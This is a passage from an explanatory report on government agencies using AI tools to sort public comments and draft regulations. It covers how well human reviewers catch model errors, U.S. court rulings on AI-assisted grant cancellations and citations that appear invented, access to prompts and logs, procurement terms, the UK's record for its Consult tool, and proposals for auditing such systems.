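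### Do people catch the mistakes?

Governments often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will check its work. No study has measured how many of a model's mistakes people catch when they check its work on public comments, but some relevant evidence exists.

Reviewers in Scotland changed about 40% of Consult's assignments, so they don't simply accept whatever they see. But they may have missed other errors. The Transport Department's tool scored much higher when people saw its answers first, which suggests that the answers influenced them.

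In *When Models Disagree*, one person labelled 40 comments alone, then revised the labels on 21 of them after seeing the models' labels. Twelve of the revised labels matched an idea that a model had suggested and nine were new, so the models' labels sometimes prompted further thought. But not every change was clearly an improvement. A student dietitian had written that many families could not improve their health "due to financial limitations". The annotator first labelled this as a point about the health of "less-affluent people", then changed the label to "population health outcomes" after seeing a quotation a model had picked out, though the original label was arguably closer to the comment.

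A wrong answer from AI can make skilled people perform worse than they would alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, although the materials contained what they needed to solve it. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch because people have less reason to expect them.

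Reviewers who check one comment at a time also can't detect some kinds of error. They can see that the software chose the wrong theme, but not that it drops facts slightly more often from comments signed by street vendors, because that pattern appears only across hundreds of comparisons.

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch the model's mistakes by planting wrong answers among the model's. Suppose it plants 100, and reviewers catch 60 of them while correcting 600 real mistakes. If the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones, reviewers also caught about 60% of the real mistakes, so there were about 1,000 and about 400 remain. The agency could then decide whether to give reviewers more time or better training. The only training DSIT lists for Consult is reading a statement that explains how the tool and model work.

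### What courts have ruled so far

American courts have no special test for rules made with AI. They ask whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem, relied only on factors that Congress allowed, and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. An article on Notice & Comment points out that a rule ignoring key evidence or major concerns will fail whether or not the agency used AI.

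No court appears to have decided whether an agency may rely on a model to read comments or write a regulation, and the closest rulings so far are about grants. In February 2026, Ascher called the arguments that an agency may not rubber-stamp a model's work "reasonable—albeit untested".

The first came from New York in May 2026. DOGE staff had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Newhouse, they told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. It flagged a grant to a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. For a study of how the plastics industry influenced city policies, its whole analysis was "#DEI". The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’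 Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes this as the endowment's largest mass termination of grants.

The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. The judge disagreed because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). According to CBS News, the judge held that the cancellations lacked statutory authority and violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection.

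The same reasoning would probably apply to comments, so an agency that adopted a model's summary could hardly blame the model if the summary left out a significant objection. But the ruling does not settle how much checking an agency must do, because the prompt in that case asked the model to pick out grants by viewpoint. An agency that asked a neutral question and got a bad answer would be in a different position.

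The second ruling concerned grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The Department of Health and Human Services had told applicants to teach "body literacy", a loosely defined understanding of how a healthy body works. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the new policy. The judge observed that the department's notices cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration the plaintiffs filed, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited; two appeared to be invented, and the other three resembled articles in different journals.

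The judge made the preliminary ruling without finding that the department had used AI. The citations were one of many problems, along with vague requirements and a lack of evidence for making every programme teach abstinence. The ruling still shows how a challenger could attack a rule by checking the agency's published sources, without seeing any prompts.

The government's lawyers tried to soften the requirements at the hearing, but the judge considered only the reasons the department had given when it acted. Under this rule, if an agency relies on a model to find the significant comments and tests the model's accuracy only after someone sues, it may be unable to use the results to defend its decision.

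### Getting access to prompts and logs

The plaintiffs in the humanities case obtained the prompts because they could demand documents and question officials under oath (ACLS, 2026). Opponents of a regulation usually can't do this, because courts normally review a rule using the record the agency compiled and allow a wider search only in unusual cases. Their access to prompts, outputs and test results in court therefore usually depends on whether these belong in that record.

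There is a good argument that an agency must disclose how it used an AI tool if it relied on the results. Courts already expect agencies to disclose and defend the technical studies and computer models behind a rule. Skerry cites an analysis by Governing for Impact, the legal group where Ascher works, which argues that an agency may similarly have to explain how it prompted an AI tool and how staff checked the results. The argument is strongest if the agency cites a model's count or summary as a reason in the final rule. It is weaker if staff used the model only to decide which comments to read first, because an agency can often keep its internal deliberations private.

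Outsiders can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but this is slow, and a rule can take effect long before a lawsuit over the records ends. In October 2025 Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four agencies that it said had not answered its requests about SweetREX and the use of AI in deregulation. The case was still unresolved in May 2026. Another group, Student Defense, sued the Department of Education the same month as Democracy Forward, seeking records on the department's apparent use of AI to review and answer comments.

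Inventories are easier to get but much less detailed. The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Skerry wants agencies to say in each document whether AI helped produce it, and to publish reports comparing AI systems with human alternatives.

### What federal policy and contracts require

The White House budget office's main memo on government use of AI, M-25-21, urges agencies to adopt the technology quickly. It also requires them to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them and keep people in charge. A system is high-impact if the government relies on its output as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, for example on people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that a tool for sorting comments falls outside this definition because officials make the decision. Even if the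 agency is wrong, members of the public generally can't go to court to enforce a budget office memo.

The order on neutral models gives agencies some power as buyers, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a summary includes the arguments people made.

Agencies could fill this gap in their own contracts. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) warns that commercial licence terms often keep a tool's design and training data secret. It cites a GAO finding that more than half of the agencies reviewed mainly bought generative AI instead of building it. An audit of a comment-sorting tool requires the exact instructions, every input and output, and the model version, but not the training data. Before signing a contract, the agency should secure the right to keep and publish these records. It should also ask for notice of updates and enough time to test the new version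 before the old one is withdrawn.

British departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under a common standard. Government policy requires these records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. DSIT's record for Consult is far more informative than a typical American inventory entry. It names the model, explains each step, reports test results, and states that the model may be biased and that its reasoning is opaque.

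The record is less useful as a guide to what the tool does now. It is dated May 2025 and describes Consult as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users, but the tool has since supported 38 live consultations. According to the record, no appeals process exists because the tool makes no decisions. Someone whose response Consult had put under the wrong theme would have to discover the mistake and then complain to the department running the consultation.

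### Easier to check, or easier to strike down?

Some critics think AI will make rules hard to defend because nobody can see why a model gave a particular answer. The Regulatory Review argues that an agency can't know whether a model considered something that Congress told the agency to ignore. Asking the model doesn't help, because its stated reason may not be what produced the answer. Lauren McFerran, who runs a technology institute for America's main union federation, told a panel in July 2026 that this could be a problem for a court trying to follow an agency's reasoning, Newhouse reports.

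Officials' thinking is also opaque, so courts check procedures and stated reasons instead of trying to discover what an official really thought. The Regulatory Review's article questions whether courts should extend the same tolerance to AI. Government has to rely on human judgment but can choose whether to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and laws protect those who report wrongdoing.

Another article on Notice & Comment argues that the law plausibly requires people to take a substantive part in rulemaking, however good the model's work is. If a court accepted this, challengers would only need to show that officials had approved a rule without thinking, even if they could find no mistake in it. An agency's best defence would be evidence of what its staff changed and why.

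*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues instead that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Its example is a recent revision of a limit on fine-particle air pollution. Changing one number took three years, and the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Few judges, legislators or citizens can examine a record like that. With AI, they could search it with little effort and find the assumptions the decision depended on.

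The article proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. If a software update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could support many decisions, so auditing costs would grow more slowly than the use of AI.

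If courts defer to agencies that pass an audit, agencies that set and run their own audits will prefer tests they can pass. An agency could win deference for a tool that identifies commenters' stances with 95% accuracy but misses rare arguments. Courts would need to ask whether the tests matched the agency's legal duty, which for comments means finding the significant ones. The agency should also let outsiders repeat the tests, as *When Models Disagree* did with public data.

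Opacity matters less when a model only sorts comments, because a court can read the comment about the fuel valve and see that "cost" is the wrong label. Software is also in some ways easier to test than the contractors agencies have long paid to do this work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor on the same panel as McFerran, recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments and cut them up to sort them. A tester can run the same comment through a model 32 times with a different signature each time, without earlier runs affecting later ones, whereas a contractor would remember the comment.

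The critics have a stronger case when a model weighs evidence or chooses a policy. A reader can't check such an answer against one comment, and a plausible explanation may conceal a factor the agency was not allowed to use. The prompt can also be the problem. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the panel that officials could tell a model to discard every comment that mentions race or gender. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would pass any accuracy test based on it. Auditors would catch the problem by reading the prompt or by planting comments that mention race.

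Commenters could do some of the checking. An agency could publish a draft summary before it makes a final decision, with a list showing where the software had placed each comment. Each boat operator could look up their comment by its number. If the software had filed a comment about the fuel valve under "cost", the operator could tell the agency while there was still time to change the rule.
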